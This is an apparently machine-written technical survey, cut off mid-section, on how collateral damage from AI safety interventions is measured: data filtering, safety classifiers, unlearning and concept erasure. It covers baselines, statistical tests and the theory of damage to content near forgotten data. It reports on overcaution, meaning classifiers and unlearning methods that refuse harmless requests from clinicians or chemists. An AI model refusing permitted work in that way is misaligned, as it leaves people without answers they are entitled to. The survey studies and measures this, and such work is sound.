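# Choosing reference distributions for measuring collateral damage from AI safety interventions

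## What a claim of "no quality loss" rests on

A *safety intervention* is a change that a developer makes to an AI model or its surroundings to prevent harm, such as removing dangerous documents from the training data, blocking certain requests, or altering a finished model so that it loses some piece of knowledge. An intervention can also affect content that nobody wanted to restrict. A filter against bioweapons may discard a paper on vaccines, and a filter against pornography may discard a painting. This loss of quality or access on legitimate content is *collateral damage*. To measure it, developers compare the system with and without the intervention on a set of inputs. That set, together with the weight that each kind of input carries in the result, is the *reference distribution*.

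*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, makes a fairly typical claim of preserved quality. The researchers removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training data and reported "no significant drop" on MMLU, Code and Prose. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, while Code and Prose are samples of text used to measure how well the model predicts the next word. The researchers also tested mathematics and looked separately at MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, reasoning that an overly aggressive filter would do most harm there. That was a sensible precaution, but a biology exam question differs from what a virologist or a poison-control doctor would ask. None of the five tests was designed to sample such specialists' work, so the result holds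 for exam questions and general text, and for specialists only as far as their questions resemble those.

### How the interventions work

In *training-data filtering*, the developer scores every document in the corpus, drops those above a threshold and trains the model on the rest. Chen and colleagues scored documents with a small language model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text. They also tried counting names from a list of dangerous entities, which takes much less compute but ignores what the surrounding text is about. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. A *false positive* is a harmless document that the filter flags although the policy in force allows it. The practice is spreading. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that use it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)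 describes removing sexual content and personal data from a model's corpus.

A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens a finished model's inputs or outputs. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples that it generates from written rules. Under those rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. When the classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or hand it to a less capable model, which is called *fallback*. The main model keeps all its knowledge, but the user either loses access to it or gets a weaker answer.

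*Unlearning* alters a model after training. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, describe the two bodies of examples that it needs. The *forget set* stands for what the method should remove, and the *retain set* holds the model's other abilities in place. A method called RMU shows how the two work together. It appeared in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), alongside a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU adjusts the model to minimize

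$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

where $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the internal activations of the edited and the original model at a word fragment $t$, $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much preservation counts. On forget text, the first term drives the activations toward a meaningless direction, so that later layers can do little with them. On retain text, the second term penalizes any departure from the original.

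The second term directly protects only what the retain set contains. For RMU, that was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The developers had also gathered retain sets specific to biology and computer security, but did not use them because RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. Little in the training therefore preserves the model's knowledge of harmless virology, except where that knowledge shares activations with Wikipedia text.

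*Concept erasure* is unlearning in an image generator, aimed at a subject, a style or a kind of content. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little predicted noise at each step until a picture appears. The method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only a short text description of the concept. A frozen copy of the generator predicts the noise twice, once with the concept in the prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions points toward the concept, and the edited copy learns to go the other way:

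$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the half-finished image, $c$ the concept and $\eta$ the strength of the push. The method uses no forget set of images, since a generator may have learned nudity or a painter's style from a large and unknown part of its training data. It also has no retain set, and the researchers instead try to limit the effect on neighboring styles by choosing which model parameters to tune.

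### The usual measures of preserved quality

The most common check for text models is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) and built from freely available exam and practice questions. Its test set has 14,079 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. The RMU developers used MMLU to check for lost knowledge, especially in subjects such as virology and computer security. Two years later, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still pairs the WMDP questions with MMLU. It calls MMLU the "retained set", although it uses MMLU for testing, not training.

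MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), tests conversation with 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, and two kinds of general knowledge. A strong language model grades the answers, which allows open-ended questions that no answer key could cover. However, the scores also reflect the grading model's biases, including a tendency to score longer answers higher.

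*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ word fragments, or tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity requires no questions or answer key, so a developer can compute it on any text, including text in a minority dialect or from a medical journal.

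Chen and colleagues put perplexity and exam accuracy on a common scale, where 1 means no change. For exams, they divide the filtered model's margin over guessing by the unfiltered model's margin. For perplexity, they take 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a rise from 10 to 11 gives 0.9.

Studies of image generators rely on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), the images come from Flickr, where the collectors searched for pairs of 80 everyday object categories and various types of scene. Crowd workers wrote the captions, five for most images. Their instructions were to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and not to give people proper names. A typical caption is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building". To test an edited generator,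 researchers use such captions as prompts and compute two numbers.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image-recognition network called Inception turns every real and every generated image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the generated set with the mean $m_w$ and covariance $C_w$ of the real set:

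$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A low FID means that the two sets of images look statistically alike. FID is computed over whole sets, so it is hard to trace a change in it to a particular kind of image.

The CLIP score, by contrast, is computed for each pair of image and caption. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million such pairs, turns a picture or a sentence into a vector. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, set negative values to zero, multiply by 2.5 and average over all pairs. They designed the score to grade captions for a given image, but erasure studies use it to grade images for a given caption.

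Studies that use COCO sample it quite differently. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasure studies usually take 10,000 or 30,000 captions, and that most COCO concepts have little to do with the erased ones. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) notes that there is no common standard for sampling. It uses 10,000 captions for nudity and a subset called MSCOCO480 for objects and styles.

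The usual measure for safety classifiers is the refusal rate on harmless requests in ordinary traffic. Anthropic, for instance, computed this rate over one month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike benchmarks, this measure uses requests from real users, but a person or model must decide which of the refused requests were harmless.

### The quantity behind the claim

Nearly all of these numbers estimate the same thing. Let $A$ be the system with the intervention and $B$ the system without it. Let $X$ be the set of inputs, $w(x)$ the weight of input $x$, and $s$ the score, with higher meaning better. The reported change in quality is

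$$\Delta = \sum_{x \in X} w(x)\,\bigl(s(A,x) - s(B,x)\bigr), \qquad \sum_{x \in X} w(x) = 1$$

and "no quality loss" means that $\Delta$ is close to zero. Perplexity fits this form after taking logarithms. FID does not, because it compares whole sets, but it depends on the choice of inputs, weights and score all the same.

| Measure | Inputs | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | Equal for each question, so subjects with more questions count for more | Right or wrong option |
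| MT-Bench | 80 questions with follow-ups | Equal for each of eight categories | Grade from a judge model |
| Perplexity | Any text the developer picks | Equal for each token, so long documents count for more | Log-probability of the actual next token |
| CLIP score | Captions of everyday photographs | Equal for each caption | Match between image and caption |
| FID | Captions of everyday photographs | Share of each kind of image in the set | Distance between feature statistics |
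| Refusal rate | Requests that users happened to send | Frequency in traffic | Refused or answered |

The developer chooses $X$, $w$ and $s$, and each choice can determine the result. Content outside $X$ has no weight, so even severe damage to it cannot appear in $\Delta$. If $w$ is based on traffic, rare questions inside $X$ count for almost nothing, even when much depends on the answers. If $s$ is accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, it may stay the same while the model's written explanations get worse. A refusal rate does not count cases where the system falls back on a weaker model instead of refusing.

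Li and colleagues formally define the goal of concept erasure as making images of the concept unlikely while keeping the expected log-likelihood of images for benign prompts about the same. That expectation is an average over benign prompts, so someone still has to decide which prompts to draw and how often.

The common choices can still be reasonable. A company that wants to know whether its typical customer will notice a new classifier has good reason to weight by traffic, but it shouldn't assume the result holds for everyone.

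### Three baselines

The system $B$ in the formula also needs choosing, and the common candidates answer different questions.

For unlearning and concept erasure, the obvious baseline is the *unmodified model*, meaning the same model before the edit. The difference between the two covers everything a user loses, whether because the method was clumsy or because the dangerous knowledge could not be removed without losing harmless knowledge close to it. For training-data filtering, the equivalent baseline is a twin model trained on the unfiltered data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained such pairs from scratch. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* did the same for models with 6.9 billion parameters, keeping every setting except the data identical so that only the filter could explain a difference. In the Anthropic experiment, both twins also trained on the same number of examples, because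 the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool. The filtered twin therefore trained on other documents in place of the missing ones, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing documents rather than only removing them.

A *model retrained without the removed data* is a stricter baseline for an unlearning method, since it shows what the model would be like if it had never seen the material. Suppose an unlearned model can no longer explain how a certain vaccine works. This is a loss compared with the unmodified model. If the retrained model can't explain it either, the unlearning method has done no harm beyond the effect of removing the data, although a vaccine researcher still can't get the explanation. This baseline is rare for large models because retraining takes so much computation. Boglioni and colleagues call it infeasible for current language models, and Gandikota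 and colleagues give a figure of 150,000 GPU hours for training one image generator on filtered data.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a training method that confines each hazardous subject to a removable module. The researchers compared the model with a module removed to the same model with the module in place, and to models trained on filtered data. Their claim that removal "did not degrade general performance" rests on how well the model predicts text, not on how well it performs practical tasks.

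For safety classifiers, the natural baseline is the same system with the classifier switched off. Anthropic made this comparison for its first Constitutional Classifiers, using requests from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The comparison isolates the refusals that the classifier adds. It cannot count refusals caused by the model's training as damage, because they occur whether the classifier is on or off. It also misses people who have given up, such as a chemist who stopped using the service after a week of blocked questions and so sends no requests.

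Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the usual comparison data include the people and content most at risk. Theory can establish how large a loss an unchanged average can hide and where to expect it. Controlled experiments on text and image models can show whether a loss appears once the test includes *adjacent content*, meaning legitimate content close in subject, wording or appearance to what the developer removed. Examples are posts in a minority dialect, questions in ordinary virology, or pictures in the style of a related painter. Auditors examine what a filter discarded and check whose content it was. Records from a deployed system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, can show which legitimate requests triggered its safeguards.

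## Theory: how averages hide damage and where it falls

### Dilution

The reported change in quality is a weighted average, so a loss that falls on a small group shrinks in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose that a group of questions makes up a share $p$ of a test, that an intervention costs $d$ points on those questions, and that the score on all other questions changes by $g$ points. The average then changes by

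$$\Delta = -p\,d + (1-p)\,g$$

If a group makes up a fraction $p$ of the questions and its score drops by $d$ points, the average falls by $p$ times $d$, provided nothing else changes. For example, if the group has 1 percent of the questions and its score drops from 70 to 40 percent correct, the average falls by only 0.3 points. A gain of about 0.3 points on the other questions would cancel that drop. Such a gain is quite possible in training-data filtering if the developer replaces the discarded documents with other useful text, as Anthropic's researchers did.

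Whether anyone would notice a fall of 0.3 points depends on the random error in the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For $n$ questions marked right or wrong and a score of $s$, it is

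$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The version of MMLU in general use has 14,042 test questions, slightly fewer than in the original paper. At a score of 70 percent, the standard error is about 0.39 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.55 points if their errors are independent, so a fall of 0.3 points would look like noise.

### Paired comparisons and separate tests

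The errors are not independent, however, because both versions of the model answer the same questions. A question that the original model finds hard is usually hard for the edited model too. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference question by question. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' marks, the standard error of the difference becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

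Suppose the two versions get different marks on 5 percent of the questions. The correlation is then about 0.88, and the standard error drops from 0.55 to 0.19 points. The fall of 0.3 points is now 1.6 standard errors, still short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact test for this situation, a one-sided version of McNemar's test. It uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the modification did no harm overall, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. In the example, the edited model loses 372 answers and gains 330, for a total of 702 disagreements. Chance alone would produce at least 372 losses about 6 percent of the time, so the test narrowly fails to detect the harm.

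Pairing helps more when the two versions rarely disagree. If the only changes were the 42 answers lost in the affected group, the paired test would easily detect the fall. But the developer would still report a fall of 0.3 points, which most readers would consider trivial, and that figure would not show that all the losses were in one group.

A separate test on the affected group works much better. With 200 questions from that group, a fall in accuracy from 70 to 40 percent has a standard error of about 4.7 points even without pairing, so the loss is more than six standard errors. Separately scoring the roughly 140 affected questions already in MMLU would also be enough.

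| Test | Fall in score (points) | Standard error (points) | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU, unpaired | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| All of MMLU, paired, 5 percent disagreement | 0.3 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| The 140 affected MMLU questions, unpaired | 30 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 200 questions from the affected group, unpaired | 30 | 4.7 | 6.3 |

The same point applies to the size of a test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates how many questions a test needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given difference. With the usual normal approximation and no pairing, detecting the 0.3-point fall in the average takes about 367,000 questions, while detecting the 30-point fall within the group takes about 40. The number needed to detect the loss through the average grows roughly with $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the group's share of the test, so halving that share requires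 about four times as many questions.

If the test contains no questions of the affected kind, $p$ is zero and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of an average that leaves those questions out. The standard error does not reflect the omission, because it measures only uncertainty about the average for the population that the questions came from.

Small tests of specific groups can be less precise than they look, because questions often come in clusters. A test might ask ten questions about one medical article, and a model that misunderstands the article may fail all ten. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, and found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. If the 200 questions in the example were clustered as strongly, the loss of 30 points would be only about two standard errors. Ignoring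 clustering seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

If suitable questions are scarce, a researcher can have the model answer each one several times. This reduces the noise from the model's randomness but not from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it.

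Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests of unaffected groups and a 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one apparent loss is 64 percent. *evalci* therefore corrects for the total number of comparisons, including those a researcher chooses not to report.

### Showing that a loss is small

"No significant drop" means that the data are compatible with no change, but they may also be compatible with a severe loss. Suppose a model's MMLU score is identical before and after an intervention. With the unpaired standard error of 0.55 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change is about ±1.1 points. If the 1 percent group had gone from 70 percent correct to zero, the average would have fallen by 0.7 points, which is well inside the interval. With the paired standard error of 0.19 points, a 37-point loss in the group would still fall within the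 interval.

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. It starts from the assumption that the loss is unacceptable and asks whether the data can rule this out. The developer first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and then measures the loss $\hat{d}$ and its standard error. The claim succeeds at the 5 percent level only if

$$\hat{d} + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

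For example, a developer sets a margin of 5 points and asks the original and edited versions of a model 200 questions from clinicians. The edited model gets 11 questions wrong that the original got right, and 9 right that the original got wrong, a net loss of 1 point. The paired standard error is 2.2 points, so the upper limit on the loss is about 4.7 points and the model passes. Without pairing, the standard error would be about 4.6 points and the upper limit 8.5, so the same loss would be inconclusive. An *equivalence test* also checks that any gain is smaller than the margin, but the loss is usually what matters for collateral damage.

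The developer should fix the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily choose one that the model happens to meet. The margin also has to apply to the group, because a model could lose every correct answer in a group with 1 percent of the questions and still meet a margin of 1 point on the MMLU average.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference the null test detects must be a false alarm. The paper builds on a method by Kaplan that also used positive controls, which are comparisons with a known difference that the procedure should detect. Both checks would suit studies of collateral damage. For instance, a developer could deliberately damage a model's knowledge of pharmacology and see whether the test set reveals the damage.

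For rare failures, such as wrongful refusals, there is a simple rule. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who sends 300 clinical questions to a system and sees no refusals can therefore rule out a refusal rate above about 1 percent, but not a rate of half a percent. Again, only trials from the relevant group count. If 10,000 ordinary requests include ten from clinicians and none are refused, the upper limit on the refusal rate is about 0.03 percent overall but 26 percent for clinicians (the approximation gives 30 percent, but it is less accurate for small $n$).

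The rule assumes that someone recognizes every failure. If an AI judge overlooks half of the wrongful refusals, finding no failures in $n$ cases only limits the rate to about $6/n$. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerance.

### Why unlearning damages the neighbors of forgotten data

Dilution explains how a loss can go unnoticed but doesn't predict who will suffer it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) derives that prediction mathematically for some unlearning methods, using a model retrained without the forget set as the baseline.

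Their simplest case is linear regression. Each example is a vector of features $x$ with a numerical answer $y$, and the model predicts the inner product $\langle\theta, x\rangle$, where $\theta$ is the vector of learned weights. The inner product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions, and zero when they are at right angles. The researchers fit the model to all $n$ examples and then unlearn one of them, $(x_f, y_f)$, by *gradient ascent*: they take $T$ small steps that increase the model's error on that example. With step size $\eta$, each step is

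$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 2\eta\,\bigl(\langle\theta_t, x_f\rangle - y_f\bigr)\,x_f$$

The expression in parentheses is a single number, so every step moves the weights along the direction of $x_f$ and no other. The prediction for a retained example $x_q$ changes only as far as $x_q$ shares that direction, in proportion to $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$. Because the loss is the squared error, the expected damage grows with the square of this inner product:

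$$\text{excess loss at } x_q = \langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \, c\,\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n), \qquad c = \left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers, and $c$ is the same for every retained example. The last term becomes negligible in a large dataset.

A two-dimensional case shows how uneven the damage can be. Suppose the forgotten example is $x_f = (1, 0)$, with a noise variance of 1 and five steps of size 0.1. Then $c = (1.2^5 - 1)^2 \approx 2.2$. A retained example at $(0.90, 0.44)$ has an inner product of 0.9 with the forgotten one and an excess loss of about 1.8. A retained example at $(0.10, 0.99)$ has an inner product of 0.1 and an excess loss of about 0.02. At $(0, 1)$ the excess loss is zero because the second weight never changes.

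Suppose one retained example lies at the near point and 99 lie at $(0.10, 0.99)$. The average excess loss is 0.04. The normal squared error is about 1, so the average error rises by 4 percent while the error on the near example almost triples.

### Random labels and the effect of further training

Another common unlearning method trains the model on random labels for the examples it should forget. Dolgova and Stich analyze this method in logistic regression, where the model computes a *logit* $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ and converts it to the probability of a yes-or-no label. A logit of 0 means 50 percent. They assume at least as many features as examples, so that the model can fit every example exactly.

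For a single forgotten example, and without the usual shrinking of weights during training, their result for a retained example reduces to

$$\langle\theta_T, x_q\rangle - \langle\theta_{\text{retrain}}, x_q\rangle = \frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\langle x_f, x_f\rangle}\,\bigl(z_T^{f} - z_0^{f}\bigr)$$

where $z_0^f$ and $z_T^f$ are the logits of the forgotten example before and after unlearning. Any change at the forgotten example carries over to the retained one, scaled by their overlap. Suppose that unlearning lowers the forgotten example's logit from 3 to 0.5. A retained example with an overlap of 0.8 loses 2 points of logit, which takes it from 88 percent confidence in the right label to 50 percent. With an overlap of 0.1, it would fall only to 85 percent.

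When several examples are forgotten, the overlap becomes the projection of $x_q$ onto their span. Longer training does not correct the error. With some weight shrinkage, the model drifts toward a logit of 0 for every input, even though the retrained model would still make confident predictions.

Developers usually try to repair such damage by also training on retained data during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich show that this can work perfectly on the retain set and still fail elsewhere. If the developer uses the whole retain set and trains to convergence with vanishingly small weight shrinkage, the unlearned model agrees on average with the retrained one on every retained training example. But a new query can combine features of retained and forgotten examples, $x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$, where the rows of $X_R$ and $X_F$ are the retained and forgotten examples, and $v_R$ and $v_F$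 give the weights on them. The unlearned model's logit for that query equals the retrained model's minus $\langle\theta_{\text{retrain}}, X_F^\top v_F\rangle$, the contribution of the forgotten part.

Two dimensions are again enough to see this. Let the only retained example be $(1, 0)$, with a logit of 2, and the forgotten example $(0.8, 0.6)$. Retraining on the retained example alone gives the weights $(2, 0)$. Random labels push the forgotten example's logit to 0 while the retained one stays at 2, and the only weights that satisfy both conditions are about $(2, -2.67)$. The two models then compare as follows:

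| Input | Coordinates | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained training example | (1, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| New query, halfway between | (0.90, 0.30) | 86% | 73% |
| New query, close to the forgotten example | (0.82, 0.54) | 84% | 55% |
| Forgotten example | (0.80, 0.60) | 83% | 50% |

A quality score taken on the retain set would show no damage. Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to a mismatch in targets, which the table also shows. The retrained model has never seen the forgotten example but still gives it 83 percent, because it resembles the retained example. Forcing this down to 50 percent requires a change that retraining would not have made, and that change also affects nearby queries.

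### Tests on images

Dolgova and Stich first tested the prediction on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on all ten digits and made it unlearn the digit 9, using either 120 steps of gradient ascent or 300 steps with random labels. They ran the experiment ten times and compared the results with retrained networks. For both methods, accuracy fell more on digits that were closer to 9 in the network's internal representation.

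Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 equally large classes. They removed half of the training images of couches and compared several unlearning methods with retraining, averaging over five runs. The other half stayed in the training data, so after good unlearning the network should still recognize couches about as well as the retrained network does. One of the methods, influence unlearning, directly estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

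| Method | All test images | Test images of couches | Retained training images of couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1 | 49.6 | 99.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 74.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 | 66.6 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 50.2 | 88.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8 | 43.0 | 97.4 |

Influence unlearning lowered overall test accuracy by only 0.6 points, but it lowered accuracy on couches by 17.6 points. Couches are 1 percent of the test images, so their loss accounts for less than 0.2 points of the overall drop, much as in the worked example on MMLU. When the researchers deleted 90 percent of the couch images instead, the model produced by influence unlearning correctly classified only 17.6 percent of the remaining training couches, compared with 98.8 percent after retraining, yet its overall test accuracy was only 2.7 points lower.

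The result also held for five classes other than couches, from apples to sharks. Gradient ascent lowered performance by 28 to 43 points on the retained images of the affected class and by 2 to 5 points on the whole test set.

The methods differ a good deal, though. Random labels reduced overall test accuracy more than gradient ascent did, lowered accuracy on the retained couches by 11 points, and left accuracy on unseen couches roughly the same as retraining did. The theory for random labels with further training suggests the reverse, with accuracy recovering on retained images and falling on unseen ones. But the theory describes training a simple model to convergence, and the researchers stopped after 20 passes through the data, so exact agreement was unlikely.

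The researchers' remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, also tests their explanation. They trained a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones and used its predictions, instead of random labels, as targets for the deleted images. This brought the main network's performance on couches much closer to that of a retrained network. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen or very dissimilar images, the shortfall on unseen couches rose from 6.6 to about 12 points. These results support the claim that bad targets cause much of the damage.

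They also describe a way to find the vulnerable neighborhood with little compute and no retraining. A developer applies one step of gradient ascent to a copy of the model, sorts the retained examples by similarity to the forget set, and checks where accuracy falls most.

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to go against the proximity effect. They used an existing method to unlearn 5,000 randomly chosen training images from a network for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. For each deleted image, they found the most similar retained image of the same class. Compared with a retrained network, accuracy was 0.31 points lower on these close neighbors and 0.49 points lower on the whole retain set. The researchers suggest that the neighbors are easier to relearn than rare images because they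 lie in crowded regions with many similar images.

A small loss is also to be expected because the method ends with training on the retain set, which includes the neighbors that the researchers tested. The loss on unseen test images was several times larger, at 2.58 points, although the researchers did not sort those images by similarity. Deleting a random eighth of the training data also differs from deleting one subject, because the forgotten images are scattered among all ten classes and have no distinct neighborhood.

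### Tests on language models

Several groups have found the same general pattern in language models, using different measures of distance. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After each unlearning run, they measured perplexity on the forgotten passages, other passages from the same cluster, and passages from the other clusters. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times in the same cluster and 2.4 times in other clusters. The order was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods they tried, but the other two methods raised perplexity far less, by 5 to 65 percent even on the forgotten passages.

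Su and colleagues then checked whether the higher perplexity meant lost knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about the passages, the model that had undergone gradient ascent lost 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on the same cluster and 2.9 on other clusters. The order is again as expected, but the difference between related and unrelated subjects is small, so a test limited to passages near the forget set would have missed a good part of the damage.

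In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured distance more finely. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write about 353,000 questions on those articles. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other influenza viruses, followed at increasing distance by articles on rhinoviruses, herd immunity, and finally unrelated subjects such as lists of films.

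The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B. All eight reduced accuracy near the target, and for most of them accuracy recovered as distance increased. Earlier evaluations of the same methods had used MMLU and reported minimal loss. The researchers also tested two of the methods, RMU and ELM, on other model families and found nearly identical curves, which suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the method.

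Two results did not fit a simple decline. The methods TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. The models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about almost the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying subject.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested Dolgova and Stich's prediction most directly. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, they measured distance inside the language model itself. They used RWKU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about real people and is then tested on related facts it should keep. The model lost more of its original answers on retained examples that were closer to the forget set. When the researchers trained more often on the closest retained examples, the score on related facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7, which suggests that they had found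 the right examples to protect.

Their results also show that MMLU reveals little about such losses. The score on related facts measures how much of the correct answer the model reproduces. Before unlearning, Llama3-8B scored 87.6 on related facts and 63.3 percent on MMLU. Across 15 variants of unlearning, the score on related facts ranged from 61.4 to 81.4, while MMLU stayed between 62.7 and 63.6 percent. The method with the lowest score on related facts, RULE trained with the PPO algorithm, had the same MMLU score as the original model. RULE rewards the model for refusing questions about the forgotten person, so some of the loss may come from unnecessary refusals rather than missing knowledge, though the user gets no answer in either case.

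### Limits of the theory

Dolgova and Stich's proofs cover linear and logistic regression with fixed features. A neural network's features also change during training, so a forgotten example can affect others in ways the formulas omit. This may matter little for brief unlearning. Xu and colleagues tracked the distances between retained examples and the forget set during training and found an average change of 1.1 percent, but only for one method on part of one benchmark.

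The proofs also cover only gradient ascent and random labels. RMU works differently, by scrambling a model's internal activations, so the evidence that it harms nearby subjects comes from experiments such as RippleBench. The theory can't be used to predict damage from training-data filtering, because a filtered model is a model trained without the removed data, and its excess loss relative to retraining is therefore zero by definition. Filtering can still harm adjacent content by removing text the model would have learned from. The theory also doesn't cover safety classifiers, which leave the model's weights unchanged.

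The experiments on language models use the unmodified model as their baseline, so their figures include losses that any removal would cause, which can be large. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues, accuracy on cats after unlearning was 9.4 points lower than the original network's. The retrained network did even worse on cats, so the unlearning method itself did not cause the drop.

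These papers define "near" by different technical measures. Dolgova and Stich measure similarity between the network's internal features, which need not match the categories that people care about. Su and colleagues use separate models that turn text into vectors, as do Rinberg and colleagues. In tests by Su and colleagues, the distance between the centers of two sets of passages only partly predicted the damage. For gradient ascent, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.43, and adding features such as passage length and vocabulary raised it to 0.54.

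Rinberg and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a third. They agreed with the computed ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but only about half the time when both were far away. Some computed neighbors are accidental. The article nearest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name.

Nobody can therefore tell from a list of social groups or professions which ones lie close to a forget set. A post in a minority dialect may be close to abusive text in a model's representation even if a human reader sees no resemblance, and a clinician's question about poisoning may be close to or far from a forget set on chemical weapons. To find out, a developer has to collect such posts and questions and measure their distance from the forget set and the model's loss on them.

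## Experiments on toxicity filtering and minority dialects

In 2021, two groups tested whether methods for making a language model less toxic, meaning less prone to insults, slurs and threats, also made it worse at African American English (AAE). AAE is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), over 30 million speakers. Both groups compared it with White-aligned English (WAE), the variety associated with white Americans.

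### Steering a model away from toxic text

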